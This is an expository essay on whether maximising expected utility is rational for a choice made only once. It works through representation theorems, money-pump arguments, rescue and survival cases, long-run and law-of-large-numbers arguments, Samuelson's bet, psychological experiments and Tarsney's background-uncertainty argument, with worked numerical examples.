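The matching chances are the agent's utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying them by 20 gives the numbers in the original table, and the last column gives the expected utilities. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so this is an interval scale. The proof turns every choice into one with two possible outcomes, like the traveller's choice when he needed the last ferry. In such a choice, the agent only has to make the better outcome as likely as possible.

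None of these steps requires repetition. In step 2 the agent decides just once which of two things it would rather have. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but Savage proved a similar theorem that derives them from preferences too. It treats rain as more likely than snow if the agent would rather win a prize in the event of rain than in the event of snow. That comparison doesn't require repetition either.

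### Why this kind of utility comes with averaging

An agent contradicts itself if it says that the numbers in the table are its von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but that it will take Safe because it is choosing only once and wants utility, not expected utility. If Safe's outcome has a utility of 4, the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and having a 20% chance of the outcome worth 20, with the outcome worth 0 otherwise. Given its utilities of 3 and 10, it must also be indifferent between Balanced and the same gamble with a 25.5% chance of the best outcome. Preferring Safe therefore means preferring a 20% chance of the best outcome to a 25.5% chance. The agent can avoid this only by violating one of the axioms, in which case the numbers are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

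The theorem still allows caution about a single draw. A more cautious agent might give up Safe's outcome only for at least a 40% chance of the best outcome, and treat Balanced's two outcomes as equivalent to 30% and 60% chances of it. On the scale from 0 to 20, its utilities for the outcomes worth 3, 4 and 10 in the original table are 6, 8 and 12. Safe now has an expected utility of 8, compared with (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 12) = 7.8 for Balanced, and neither Likely nor Long shot can reach 8. The agent therefore maximises expected utility by taking Safe. Its utilities already reflect its caution, so refusing to average them as well would count that caution twice.

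*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which assigns utilities to options as well as to outcomes. In this theory, an option's utility measures how strongly an agent wants to choose it, and equals the probability-weighted average of how strongly the agent wants each way it could turn out. An option's utility is therefore the same as its expected utility, so choosing the option with the most utility means choosing the one with the most expected utility. However, someone who doubts that averages should guide a single choice can equally doubt that the strength of a desire is an average.

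### Utility as an independent measure of value

The contradiction disappears if "utility" means something other than a record of preferences between lotteries. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes two views among decision theorists. On the operational or formalist view, the only psychological facts are about which prospects a person prefers, and a utility function conveniently describes that ranking. On the substantive or realist view, how strongly someone prefers one thing to another is a real fact about their mind, which their choices may reveal but do not create. Other writers take utility to measure how good an outcome is, regardless of what anyone prefers.

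Suppose the numbers in the table are years of good health and the four options are treatments. A patient thinks every extra year adds the same amount of value, but she prefers Safe's guaranteed four years to Balanced. These views are consistent. If her preferences between lotteries match those of the cautious agent, she satisfies all the axioms. She then maximises expected utility on a scale where 3, 4 and 10 years have utilities of 6, 8 and 12, rather than the expected number of years. The theorem guarantees that she maximises the average on some scale, but this need not be the scale on which she measures value.

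A formalist can reply that most outcomes are not measured in years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an ascetic monk with a happy libertine and suggests that there may be no right answer about which of them has the better life. A person's preferences between lotteries can be used to assign numbers to anything that person can rank, without a common unit of goodness. If someone claims that the gap between two outcomes is six times as large as another gap, but none of their preferences reflect this, it is hard to know what would make the claim true.

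A realist can reply that the same preferences fit more than one description. Suppose we replace each of an agent's utilities with its square root, and say that the agent ranks options by the average of the squares of these new numbers. The agent makes the same choices, but under this description it does not maximise the average of the numbers assigned to outcomes. According to the Encyclopedia, several philosophers have objected on these grounds that people who *can* be represented as maximising expected utility need not actually do so. A defender could define having certain utilities as having the corresponding preferences. But then "maximise expected utility" just means "have preferences that satisfy the axioms", and gives no separate reason to satisfy them.

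Both meanings of "utility" are legitimate, but an agent who wants to maximise utility without the expectation contradicts itself if it uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. If it uses an independent measure of value, its position is consistent, and the theorem alone cannot show that it should average that value. But having an independent measure is not a reason to reject averaging. Wedgwood, for example, thinks that rational choices maximise expected goodness rather than expected preference satisfaction, and he assumes from the start that some kind of expectation is the right thing to maximise.

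### What one choice can reveal

Suppose an observer knows how an agent ranks the seven outcomes, knows the probabilities, and sees it choose one of the four options. The observer cannot conclude that the agent has broken an axiom, because each option has the highest expected utility on some utility scale that preserves this ranking. A single choice can show a mistake in special cases, such as when the agent takes an option that another stochastically dominates.

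Two choices can be enough to show that an agent violates independence. Suppose the agent prefers Safe to Balanced, and then has to choose between two plans that depend on a fair coin. Both plans give the outcome worth 10 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, one plan gives Safe and the other gives Balanced. If the agent prefers the plan with Balanced, it has violated independence, whatever its utilities are. An agent that uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule with *p*² as its weighting has these preferences. It scores Safe above Balanced, but scores the plan with Balanced at about 5.96 and the plan with Safe at 5.5.

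Someone who chooses only once will never provide the second piece of evidence. A stronger objection is that coherence is a relation between several choices, so a single choice can be neither coherent nor incoherent. This objection applies even to a long-lived agent that begins by choosing one complete plan for every situation it might face.

The usual reply is that the axioms apply to the preferences an agent has now, including those it never acts on. A traveller can prefer a hostel to the street, and prefer a 90% chance of getting home over the hostel, even if nobody offers her either choice. If she also prefers the street to the 90% chance, her preferences form a cycle before she chooses anything. This seems right as far as it goes. An agent that uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must have such preferences, because its utility for an outcome represents what chance of something better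 it would accept in exchange. Without them, it has no such utilities, and its one choice has no expected utility on that scale.

But the theorem requires an agent to have a great many preferences they never act on. Wedgwood separates *coherence axioms*, such as transitivity and independence, from *structure axioms*, which require an agent to rank every prospect in an infinite set. The proof needs the structure axioms, but an agent can maximise expected utility without satisfying them, and Wedgwood argues that even rational people do not satisfy them. Savage's theorem is especially demanding because it requires every outcome to have an option that produces it in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an act that would bring total bliss for everyone, even if a meteor wiped out the human race.

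An agent with fewer preferences may have utilities that are only partly settled. Suppose it is sure that Safe's outcome is better than a 16% chance of the best outcome and worse than a 29% chance, but has no view about the chances in between. The utility of Safe's outcome could then be anything from 3.2 to 5.8. Balanced has an expected utility of 5.1, assuming its own outcomes have utilities of 3 and 10. That is within the range for Safe, so the agent's preferences don't determine which of the two it should take. The agent can still satisfy the coherence axioms, but they don't settle this choice, so it has to form a new preference.

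### Money pumps

Even if the axioms apply to preferences that an agent never acts on, the agent needs a reason to satisfy them. The best-known reason is the money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines this as an argument that an otherwise rational agent who violates a requirement would, in some possible situation where it knows in advance what choices it will face, pay for something it could have kept for free.

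His opening example, from a 1955 paper, is about a dean and a new professor who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. His preferences run in a circle. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges the professor has his original offer and $60 less.

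The professor can avoid this if he knows what the dean will offer and thinks ahead. He can use *backward induction*, which means working out what he would do at the last choice and using this to decide what to do at earlier ones:

- At the third offer, he would pay to exchange the associate professorship for the full one.
- Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with the full professorship and $60 less. He prefers to keep the assistant professorship, so he declines.
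- Accepting the first offer leaves him with the assistant professorship for $20. He prefers this to the full professorship, so he accepts and stops there.

He has paid $20 for something he prefers to his original offer, which is an ordinary purchase.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a version of the money pump that works against agents who think ahead. If the agent declines an offer, the exploiter makes it again, so declining does not guarantee that the agent keeps what it has. Dougherty (2014) explains in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that an agent using backward induction then accepts all three trades. But this argument assumes that the agent would still expect to choose rationally later, even after an irrational choice. An agent that had just acted irrationally might reasonably trust itself less.

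Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption by arranging the offers so that each choice recommended by backward induction ends the sequence. With the dean's contracts, it works like this:

1. The professor can pay $20 to secure the full professorship at once, or decline and continue.
2. If he declines, he can take the associate professorship at once, or continue.
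3. If he continues again, he chooses between the assistant professorship and the full one, at no charge.

At the third choice he would take the assistant professorship. At the second he would therefore take the associate professorship, which he prefers to the assistant one. So his first choice is between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, and he pays the $20. He could have had the full professorship for nothing by declining twice and then choosing it. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a longer version that takes more than $1,000,000 from an agent with circular preferences.

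*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the real problem is following a plan that is certain to be worse than another available plan, not losing money. The same problem can arise without circular preferences. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that agents who avoid or seek out gambles with unknown probabilities also give up, for no gain, what they could have kept. Their argument also does not assume that an agent trusts its own rationality after an irrational choice.

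Independence has a similar defence. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson describes its usual form, a sequence of choices in which anyone who violates independence must act against their own preferences. The agent with Buchak's rule and the coin is an example. Suppose it chooses between Safe and Balanced after the flip, and only if the coin lands heads. Before the flip, someone offers to commit it to Balanced in exchange for 0.1 units of utility, whatever happens. The agent knows that it would choose Safe after heads, so it scores declining at 5.5 and accepting at about 5.86, and it accepts. But it could have declined and taken Balanced after heads, which would have left it 0.1 units better off on every combination of coin and ticket.

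Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and a strong version of independence. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

### Does an avoidable loss matter to someone who will never face it?

Someone who makes a single choice cannot lose money over a sequence of trades. If money pumps were only warnings about exploitation, they would give such a person no reason to satisfy the axioms. A person who deals with exploiters every day would have a much stronger reason.

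But under Gustafsson's definition, the situation only has to be possible, not likely. He accepts that paying the dean at the first step of the improved money pump is rational for someone with the professor's preferences. He objects to the structure of those preferences, which makes a free option unavailable to the person who has them. On this view, the sequence of offers is a test, and preferences that fail it are defective even if nobody ever makes the offers.

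This argument is fairly convincing for circular preferences. The professor has a problem even if he can choose only once, because he prefers another of the three contracts to whichever one he signs. The argument is weaker for independence. An agent that prefers Safe to Balanced, but reverses that preference when a coin flip is involved, has no problem when it faces either choice alone. It has a problem only because its preference after the flip differs from the plan it preferred before the flip.

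An agent can avoid that trouble through *resolute choice*, which means adopting the best plan at the start and keeping to it. The agent would decline to pay the 0.1, wait for the coin, and then take Balanced even though by then it would prefer Safe. Gustafsson rejects this policy. The main part of his book assumes that an agent should judge its options only by the parts of the decision that it can still reach, and after heads it can no longer reach the result for tails. That is a strong objection to someone who has to keep acting against their present preferences, but it has no force against someone who commits to a plan in one step and has nothing further to choose. So for a strictly one-time choice, independence needs support that does not depend on what an agent would do later.

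A more direct argument for independence relies on the fact that only one outcome will occur. If the coin lands heads, the agent will not get the 10 it would have received for tails, so the 10 cannot make up for a bad result as a shop's good day can make up for a bad one. The 10 therefore seems irrelevant to whether Safe or Balanced is better after heads. If results in different states cannot compensate for each other, that is a reason to evaluate each state separately, as independence requires. People who think that a single choice is special often stress that nothing will compensate them for a bad result, but this point supports independence.

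The cautious agent can answer that it cares about the whole distribution, not only what happens in each state. The coin halves the probability that Balanced will leave it with just 3, from 0.7 to 0.35, so taking Balanced no longer seems so reckless. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives another example. A mother has one treat to give to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben, and she prefers to toss a coin. It would be absurd to call her irrational for caring about fairness. But if the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities fit her preference, because the average of two numbers cannot be higher than both.

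As with regret in Allais's example, one can keep independence by counting fairness as part of the outcome, so that "Abbie gets it after a fair toss" is better than "Abbie gets it because her mother picked her". This works well for the mother because the fairness of the toss is part of what happens. It is less clear that the *probability* of a bad result is part of what happens to an agent that ends up with a good one. An agent that still cares about that probability has a consistent reason to reject independence, but it must then accept that its preference between two options in one state can depend on what it would have received in another.

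### Counting each individual's chance

Some arguments for averaging rely on neither the axioms nor repeated choices. They concern choices about helping others and begin with an independent measure of value, such as the number of lives saved. Tomasik (2007), in *Why Maximize Expected Value?*, imagines three kittens stuck in trees. A rescuer can either save one for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving all three and a 50% chance of saving none. The expected number saved is 1 for the certain rescue and 1.5 for the gamble.

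Each kitten has a 1/3 chance of being saved if the rescuer saves one at random, and a 1/2 chance if the rescuer gambles. The gamble therefore gives every kitten a better chance, even though the rescue happens only once.

Tomasik shows that this works for any numbers. Suppose there are *N* individuals in danger, that *T* of them will be saved, and that chance decides which ones. If exactly *t* are saved, each has a probability of *t*/*N* of being among them. Each individual's overall chance is therefore:

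P(*T* = 0) × 0/*N* + P(*T* = 1) × 1/*N* + … + P(*T* = *N*) × *N*/*N* = E(*T*)/*N*

where E(*T*) is the expected number saved. Maximising that number is the same as maximising each individual's chance. Suppose the utilities in the running example are the numbers of people saved out of twenty in danger. Each person's chance of survival is then 25.5% under Balanced, 20% under Safe, 18% under Likely and 14.5% under Long shot. These are the same percentages as in the proof, but here they are real chances that twenty people have, and all twenty would want the rescuer to choose Balanced.

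The argument works only if everyone stands to gain the same benefit. As Tomasik points out, a one-half chance of avoiding a cold is not better than a one-third chance of avoiding malaria. To compare them, each person needs a way to weigh the size of a benefit against its probability. The argument can't assume that people do this by averaging, because that is what it is meant to prove.

It also matters that nobody knows in advance who will be saved. If the safe option would save one particular kitten, that kitten is certain to be saved under it but has only a 1/2 chance under the gamble. Joe Carlsmith and Vikram Balasubramanian discuss this problem in *Expected Utility Maximization*, comparing saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If the single survivor is picked at random, each person's chance is 0.1% under the safe option and 1% under the gamble. They argue that the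 verdict should be the same if the survivor is fixed, because giving everyone an equal chance of being the one saved is no worse than giving the whole chance to one arbitrary person. That is plausible for a rescuer who cares about everyone equally, though under the gamble the person who would certainly have lived faces a 99% chance of death.

Their other arguments apply to the rescuer's own preferences. In one, the rescuer draws from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and everyone is saved if ball 1 comes up. Bob, one of the 1,000, would be no better or worse off if ball 2 saved him instead, since the two balls are equally likely. The same is true of everyone else. By moving people from ball 1 to other balls, the rescuer can arrange for each ball to save ten people. This turns the gamble into a guarantee of saving ten, which is clearly better than saving one.

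Each move leaves Bob's chance of survival unchanged but changes the rescuer's chances. Moving Bob to ball 2 reduces the probability that nobody survives from 99% to 98%. A rescuer who especially wants to avoid saving nobody would see every move as an improvement. They could then prefer saving ten people for certain to saving one for certain, and still prefer saving one for certain to the original gamble. The argument works only for a rescuer who thinks the value of saving Bob does not depend on how many others survive with him.

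Carlsmith and Balasubramanian also build the gamble from smaller bets. Suppose a rescuer prefers an even chance of saving five people to saving one for certain, and an even chance of saving fifteen to saving five for certain. Replacing the five lives in the first bet with the second bet gives a one-in-four chance of saving fifteen, which the rescuer should prefer to saving one for certain. If an even chance of saving twice as many people is always at least as good as saving the original number for certain, then after seven steps a 1-in-128 chance of saving 128 is at least as good as saving one for certain. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better still, because both the probability and the number saved are higher.

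Replacing one prize with another in this way applies the independence axiom again, this time to lives. The argument can persuade someone who already accepts each small bet but dislikes the combined gamble. But a rescuer who uses Buchak's rule with *p*² as the weighting values an even chance of saving fifteen people at 3.75 lives, and so refuses the second bet. The doubling also assumes that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian acknowledge that such claims go beyond expected utility theory, which does not determine the value of a life. None of this reasoning transfers easily to the patient choosing between treatments, because her ten possible years of health are not ten people with separate chances.

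Tomasik considers an even more isolated choice. The only sentient being in the universe learns that two million people will exist for an hour, suffer torture and vanish. One button gives a one-in-a-million chance of sparing all of them, and another will certainly spare one. Only one press is possible, and nobody will ever face such a choice again. The gamble spares two people in expectation, and the certain option spares one. The two million would still vote for the gamble if they did not know who would be spared, but Tomasik thinks this argument for the gamble could fail in more complicated cases.

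Tomasik considers whether quantum mechanics could justify averaging in a one-time choice. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the world. If the button's success depends on such an event, the average describes what happens across all the branches, and the choice is not a single trial. But this argument also requires a reason to weight the branches by their quantum probabilities, and much ordinary uncertainty does not come from quantum events. For example, a bet on an unproved mathematical claim has the same result in every branch. Tomasik ultimately relies on the intuition that an outcome's importance should be proportional to its probability, but people who reject such averaging deny this.

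## Do long-run averages give a reason for a choice that is not repeated?

Some agents measure value independently of their preferences between lotteries, like the patient who counts years of good health. They still need a reason to average that value, and one common reason is that choosing by the average yields more value in the long run.

Suppose the agent will draw from the box a hundred times, with the ticket going back after each draw, and that the utilities of the hundred results add up. In any one draw, Balanced has only a 0.4 probability of beating Likely. But it loses by 3 on an A ticket, and wins by 10 on a B ticket and 3 on a C ticket. Its average lead per draw is:

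(0.6 × −3) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.5

The standard deviation of this lead is about 5.84. Over *n* independent draws, the expected lead is *n* times as large, but the standard deviation is only √*n* times as large. Balanced therefore becomes more and more likely to be ahead:

| Number of draws | Expected lead of Balanced | Standard deviation | Probability that Balanced is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
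| 1 | 1.5 | 5.84 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 15 | 18.5 | about 0.8 |
| 25 | 37.5 | 29.2 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | 150 | 58.4 | about 0.995 |

An agent that just wants the best chance of coming out ahead would take Likely for one draw and Balanced for a hundred.

The general result is the *weak law of large numbers*. As the same gamble is repeated independently, the average result becomes increasingly likely to fall within any chosen distance of the gamble's expected utility. For example, the average of a hundred draws with Balanced is usually within about 0.6 of its expected utility, 5.1.

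### Objections to the long-run argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many decisions, such as whom to marry or where to live, come up only a few times. It adds that someone who marries twice faces different possible outcomes, with different probabilities, the second time, and that it is unclear why facts about a long series of identical gambles should matter to such a person.

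Real trials may also affect each other. If one course of antibiotics fails to cure a patient, the next is less likely to work, because resistant bacteria may have spread through the body.

The calculation above also assumes that utilities add up, which they often don't. Winning $10 million over ten games of roulette is not worth ten times as much as winning $1 million in one, because each extra million matters less. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, shows that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not justify adding utilities. In his example, someone chooses between $400 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If her utility for a total of *x* dollars is the logarithm of 1 + *x*, she takes the $400 when she faces the choice once or twice. But if she has to commit to one option for many rounds, she prefers the gamble. Adding her utilities for the separate rounds would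 wrongly predict that she takes the $400 however many rounds there are.

Finally, an agent who chooses Balanced could still end up behind. If all hundred tickets were A, Likely would bring 600 and Balanced 300. The probability of this is less than 1 in 10²², but the law of large numbers does not rule it out. The agent still has to decide whether a 0.995 probability of being ahead justifies the risk of being behind. The agent chooses between the two policies only once, so the long-run argument relies on probabilities to guide a single choice, which is what it was supposed to justify.

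In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney reports a general consensus that long-run arguments fail. He adds that the usual versions need an infinite series of gambles, which nobody faces.

### A lifetime of different choices

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks some of these problems can be fixed. In *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, he starts with the reliance on infinity. An agent could *minimise* expected utility in its first 10¹⁰⁰ decisions and maximise it from then on. In the infinite limit, its average result would be the same as that of an agent that always maximises, so a result about the limit alone cannot favour either agent.

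Schwarz replies that averages converge quickly. His textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the probability that a fair coin lands tails at most 40% of the time. It is 0.377 for ten tosses, 0.028 for a hundred, and less than one in a million for a thousand.

He then considers an agent who faces a series of different decisions instead of the same one every time. A strategy is a choice of one option in each decision, and its expected total utility is the sum of the expected utilities of those options. If the states in the different problems are independent, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up. The central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, then implies under some further conditions that the total will probably be close to its expected value. The strategy that maximises expected utility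 in each decision has the highest expected total, so it will probably bring the most utility overall.

This is an improvement, because a person who marries once and chooses a career once still makes thousands of other decisions. But one of the further conditions is that no single decision has much larger stakes than all the others together. Suppose the agent makes a hundred ordinary draws and one in which every utility is a thousand times larger. If the ticket in the large draw is A, Balanced yields 3,000 less than Likely, and the hundred ordinary draws make up only about 150 of that. So the probability that always taking Balanced beats always taking Likely drops to about 0.4, the same as for a single draw. The repaired argument therefore covers choices with unusually high stakes least well, and those are the choices in which people are most likely to stress that they have only one chance.

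Long-run averages don't help someone with no other choices to make, like the person in the philosopher Charles Peirce's example whose whole future depends on one card. Schwarz suggests that one could defend expected utility for normal cases first and then argue that the same principle should apply to all cases, but that second step would need its own justification.

Zhao uses a series of decisions differently in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that all but the most risk-averse agents, when they consider the whole series to which a moral decision belongs, would prefer to take the option with the highest expected value every time. For example, the agent that uses Buchak's rule with the weighting *p*² takes Safe for one draw but Balanced for a hundred. Zhao's conclusion applies to the extent that the whole series should guide each choice within it. Someone who cares about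 their total impact over a lifetime has good reason to accept this, but a person with only one decision to make has no larger series to consider.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss raised two difficulties in the comments on Schwarz's post. The first is that the law of large numbers is about averages, but an agent cares about its total. If a coin brings +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average after 10,000 tosses is almost certainly close to 0, but the total has a standard deviation of 100. The total gets harder to predict as the series gets longer. Schwarz replies that the total will still be close to its expected value. This is true relative to the number of draws, which is enough to compare two strategies with different averages. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, the standard deviation of Balanced's lead over Likely rises from 58 to 584, but the expected lead rises from 150 to 15,000.

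Pruss's second difficulty is more serious. He describes an infinite series of independent gambles, each with a positive expected value, in which someone who accepts them all will almost certainly lose without limit. A simpler series shows how this can happen. Let gamble number *k* pay 2ᵏ⁺¹ with probability 1/2ᵏ and lose 1 otherwise. Every gamble has an expected value above 1. But the probabilities of winning, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, add up to only 1, so the agent will almost certainly win just a few times and then lose 1 in every later gamble.

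Pruss concludes that either an agent should sometimes not maximise expected utility, or a policy can be rational even though it will almost certainly do worse in the end than some other policy. The second possibility is awkward for Schwarz, whose argument seems to recommend maximising expected utility because other policies will almost certainly do worse. Schwarz points out that such series don't meet the conditions of his argument and that human lives are finite. He has no firm view about the infinite cases, and allows that one perhaps shouldn't always maximise expected utility.

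### Staking everything on each toss

Schwarz's own counterexample is easier to picture. Someone has £1 and can bet all her money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads triples her money and tails destroys it. If her utility equals her wealth in pounds, betting raises her expected utility every time, since half of three is 1.5. After *n* tosses, her expected wealth is 1.5ⁿ pounds, but the probability that she has anything left is only 1/2ⁿ:

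| Tosses | Expected wealth | Probability of having anything left | Wealth if she has won every toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.50 | 1 in 2 | £3 |
| 10 | about £58 | 1 in 1,024 | £59,049 |
| 20 | about £3,325 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about £3.5 billion |

Maximising expected utility at every step therefore makes it almost certain that she ends up with nothing.

The long-run argument fails here because the results multiply instead of adding up. Wins cannot make up for a loss, since a single loss reduces the whole product to zero. The example also violates Schwarz's assumption that earlier choices do not affect which decisions the agent faces later, because she cannot bet again once she has lost her money.

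The law of large numbers applies again when the stakes are fixed. In an exercise in Schwarz's textbook, an investor receives £100,000 every year and can put it in a bank that pays no interest or in a new startup. Each startup has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pays nothing. If the investor never reinvests her profits, a single success in ten years brings her as much as the bank would have, and the probability of at least one success is about 89%. If she stakes everything she has in each round, the probability that she is bankrupt after ten rounds is more than 99.9999%.

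None of this shows that a sensible gambler must abandon expected utility, because she may refuse the first bet and still maximise it if an extra pound is worth less to her the more she has. For example, if her utility is the square root of her wealth, keeping £1 has a utility of 1 and betting it has an expected utility of about 0.87. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she does best by betting a quarter of her money each time. With 50 heads in 100 tosses, that would multiply her money by about 360.

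But a different utility function for money does not defend the general claim that maximising expected utility probably leads to the most utility in the long run, because the coin could triple or destroy units of utility instead of pounds. To maximise expected utility, she would then have to keep betting, and she would almost certainly lose everything. A defender of expected utility has to say that a tiny chance of an enormous amount of utility is worth that near-certain loss, and the law of large numbers cannot show this.

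### Refusing one bet but accepting a hundred

With a fixed stake, the tripling coin becomes a bet that either wins twice the stake or loses it. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalls offering some colleagues this bet, with $200 to win and $100 to lose. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He would make money overall if he won at least 34 of the 100 tosses, and the probability of that is more than 0.99.

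Samuelson thought this was a mistake for anyone who maximises expected utility. He agreed that the colleague would almost certainly gain, but pointed out that a loss of as much as $10,000 was possible. Someone who considered only the probability of a gain would also risk a million dollars for a 0.51 chance of winning a million, which few people would do.

His theorem assumes that the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. The proof works backwards:

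1. After 99 bets, the colleague would rather not take another one, whatever he has won or lost so far. So 99 bets are better for him than 100.
2. For the same reason, 98 bets are better than 99.
3. Repeating this step all the way down shows that taking no bets is better than taking 100.

The assumption about wealth is strong, because it requires him to refuse the bet even if he has just won $15,000. Suppose that a dollar below his present wealth matters 2.5 times as much to him as a dollar above it. A single bet then has an expected utility of (0.5 × 200) − (0.5 × 250) = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets bring a gain of $400 with a probability of 1/4, a gain of $100 with a probability of 1/2, and a loss of $200 with a probability of 1/4. Their expected utility is 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he accepts both. Samuelson's assumption no longer holds, because after winning the first bet he can lose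 the second without falling below his starting point.

Samuelson himself warned in a footnote that a long series of bets could be worth accepting if a single bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". But Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, notes that Ross's result requires a limit on how bad losses can be and no limit on how good gains can be.

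Whelan finds that people who become less cautious as they get richer can find an offer less attractive when it includes more bets. With one standard utility function, −1 divided by wealth, a person needs wealth of just over $400 to accept Samuelson's bet once but $1,103 to accept a series of eleven. His calculations leave out any series in which someone could lose all their wealth. The disagreement is therefore about which utility functions are realistic, and both sides accept that the answer depends on more than the probability of a gain.

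This also shows a gap in Megiddo's argument that anyone must eventually prefer the gamble on $1,000 to a guaranteed $400 per round because the gamble will almost certainly pay more over enough rounds. If a person's caution doesn't change with their wealth, and they value one such gamble at $350, they will value a thousand independent ones at $350,000 and still prefer the guaranteed $400,000.

Samuelson thought that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of one hundredth the size, with $2 to win and $1 to lose. The colleague could then lose at most $100 in total, and his expected gain would be $50. The hundred bets are safer for him because he takes a smaller share of each. Similarly, an insurer that covers more ships increases the most it could lose, but it can reduce each owner's risk by sharing the risk of the same ships among more owners.

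If utilities add up across draws, as in the opening example, repeating the choice does not change how expected utility ranks the options, because a hundred draws multiply every option's expected utility by a hundred.

### How people treat single and repeated gambles

Psychologists have found that people, like Samuelson's colleague, often choose differently when they will play a gamble many times. In one experiment, researchers gave people sets of 17 gambles, each displayed with its expected value. Most people did not pick the gamble with the highest expected value for a single play, and some said calculation was irrelevant to a gamble they would play only once. When they could repeat the gamble, they picked the one with the highest expected value.

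Keren and Wagenaar (1987), in *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, tested whether known violations of expected utility also occur when gambles are repeated. One is the *certainty effect*. For example, a person might prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £45, but prefer a 20% chance of £45 to a 25% chance of £30. As in Allais's pair of choices, no utilities for the money can explain both preferences, because the second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Keren and Wagenaar compared single gambles with gambles that people were asked to imagine playing 10 or 100 times, and the effect disappeared with repetition.

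Repetition might matter because a hundred plays of the 80% chance of £45 bring £3,600 on average, and will almost certainly bring more than the £3,000 from taking the certain £30 each time. Someone who took the certain £30 in a single choice to avoid getting nothing therefore has little reason to take the certain £3,000.

The effect may not disappear completely, though, because *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* challenges the earlier finding. The paper also reports that repetition seems to change people's choices in non-monetary decisions, at least when they think it reasonable to add up the outcomes. Adding them up would be harder to accept for a series of patients, each of whom lives or dies, than for a series of payments to one person.

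Keren (1991), in *Additional tests of utility theory under unique and repeated conditions*, says that utility theory is supposed to treat single and repeated gambles alike. The theory does evaluate them in the same way, but a person who follows it can still choose differently in the two cases. As the example with the 2.5 weighting shows, someone can refuse one bet, accept two and maximise expected utility both times. The certainty effect in single choices is a clearer violation of the theory. But these experiments show only how people choose, and people might be wrong to treat a single choice differently.

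### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney has a different argument for following averages in a single choice. He divides the value of an outcome into a *simple payoff*, which comes from the chosen option, and a *background payoff*, which the choice does not affect. For instance, a young person choosing a pension fund cares about her total wealth at retirement, which will come partly from the fund and partly from everything else she owns. If she is unsure how much the rest will be worth, this uncertainty can change which options stochastically dominate others.

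Suppose that the utilities of the four options are additions to an uncertain background, and that the background does not depend on the option or the ticket. Let it follow a *Laplace distribution* centred on zero. This has a peak in the middle and tails that shrink exponentially on both sides, with the density:

(1/2ρ) × e^(−|*x*|/ρ)

The number ρ measures how spread out the background is. If ρ = 5, it is within about 3.5 of zero half the time. The probabilities of reaching various totals are then:

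| Total of at least | Safe | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| 10 | 0.151 | 0.236 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.032 |

Balanced is now more likely than Safe to reach any given total, including totals between the table's rows, so it stochastically dominates Safe. Without the background, it could not dominate Safe, because only Safe guaranteed 4. Once the background can be negative, Safe no longer guarantees any total, and Balanced's chance of an extra 6 outweighs its small extra risk at every total.

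Tarsney proves in general that, given enough background uncertainty with sufficiently heavy tails, an option with a higher expected value will stochastically dominate one with a lower expected value, even if the choice is never repeated. He proposes that an option is rational if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it. In the running example, Balanced dominates Safe once ρ is above about 3.2 and dominates all three other options once ρ is above about 9.5. An agent that accepts Tarsney's principle would then have to choose Balanced, which also maximises expected utility.

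Small chances of huge payoffs require much more background uncertainty. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 million, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 10, but it doesn't dominate Safe unless ρ is at least about 4.5 million. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, because it permits people to turn down such long shots. Tarsney (2025) lists a later paper on the subject, *Expected Value, to a Point*, as forthcoming.

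Whether Balanced dominates Safe depends on the shape of the background as well as its size. If the background were a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, Balanced would never dominate Safe, however wide the distribution was. At extremely low totals, the difference between Balanced's worst result of 3 and Safe's 4 would always outweigh Balanced's chance of a 10.

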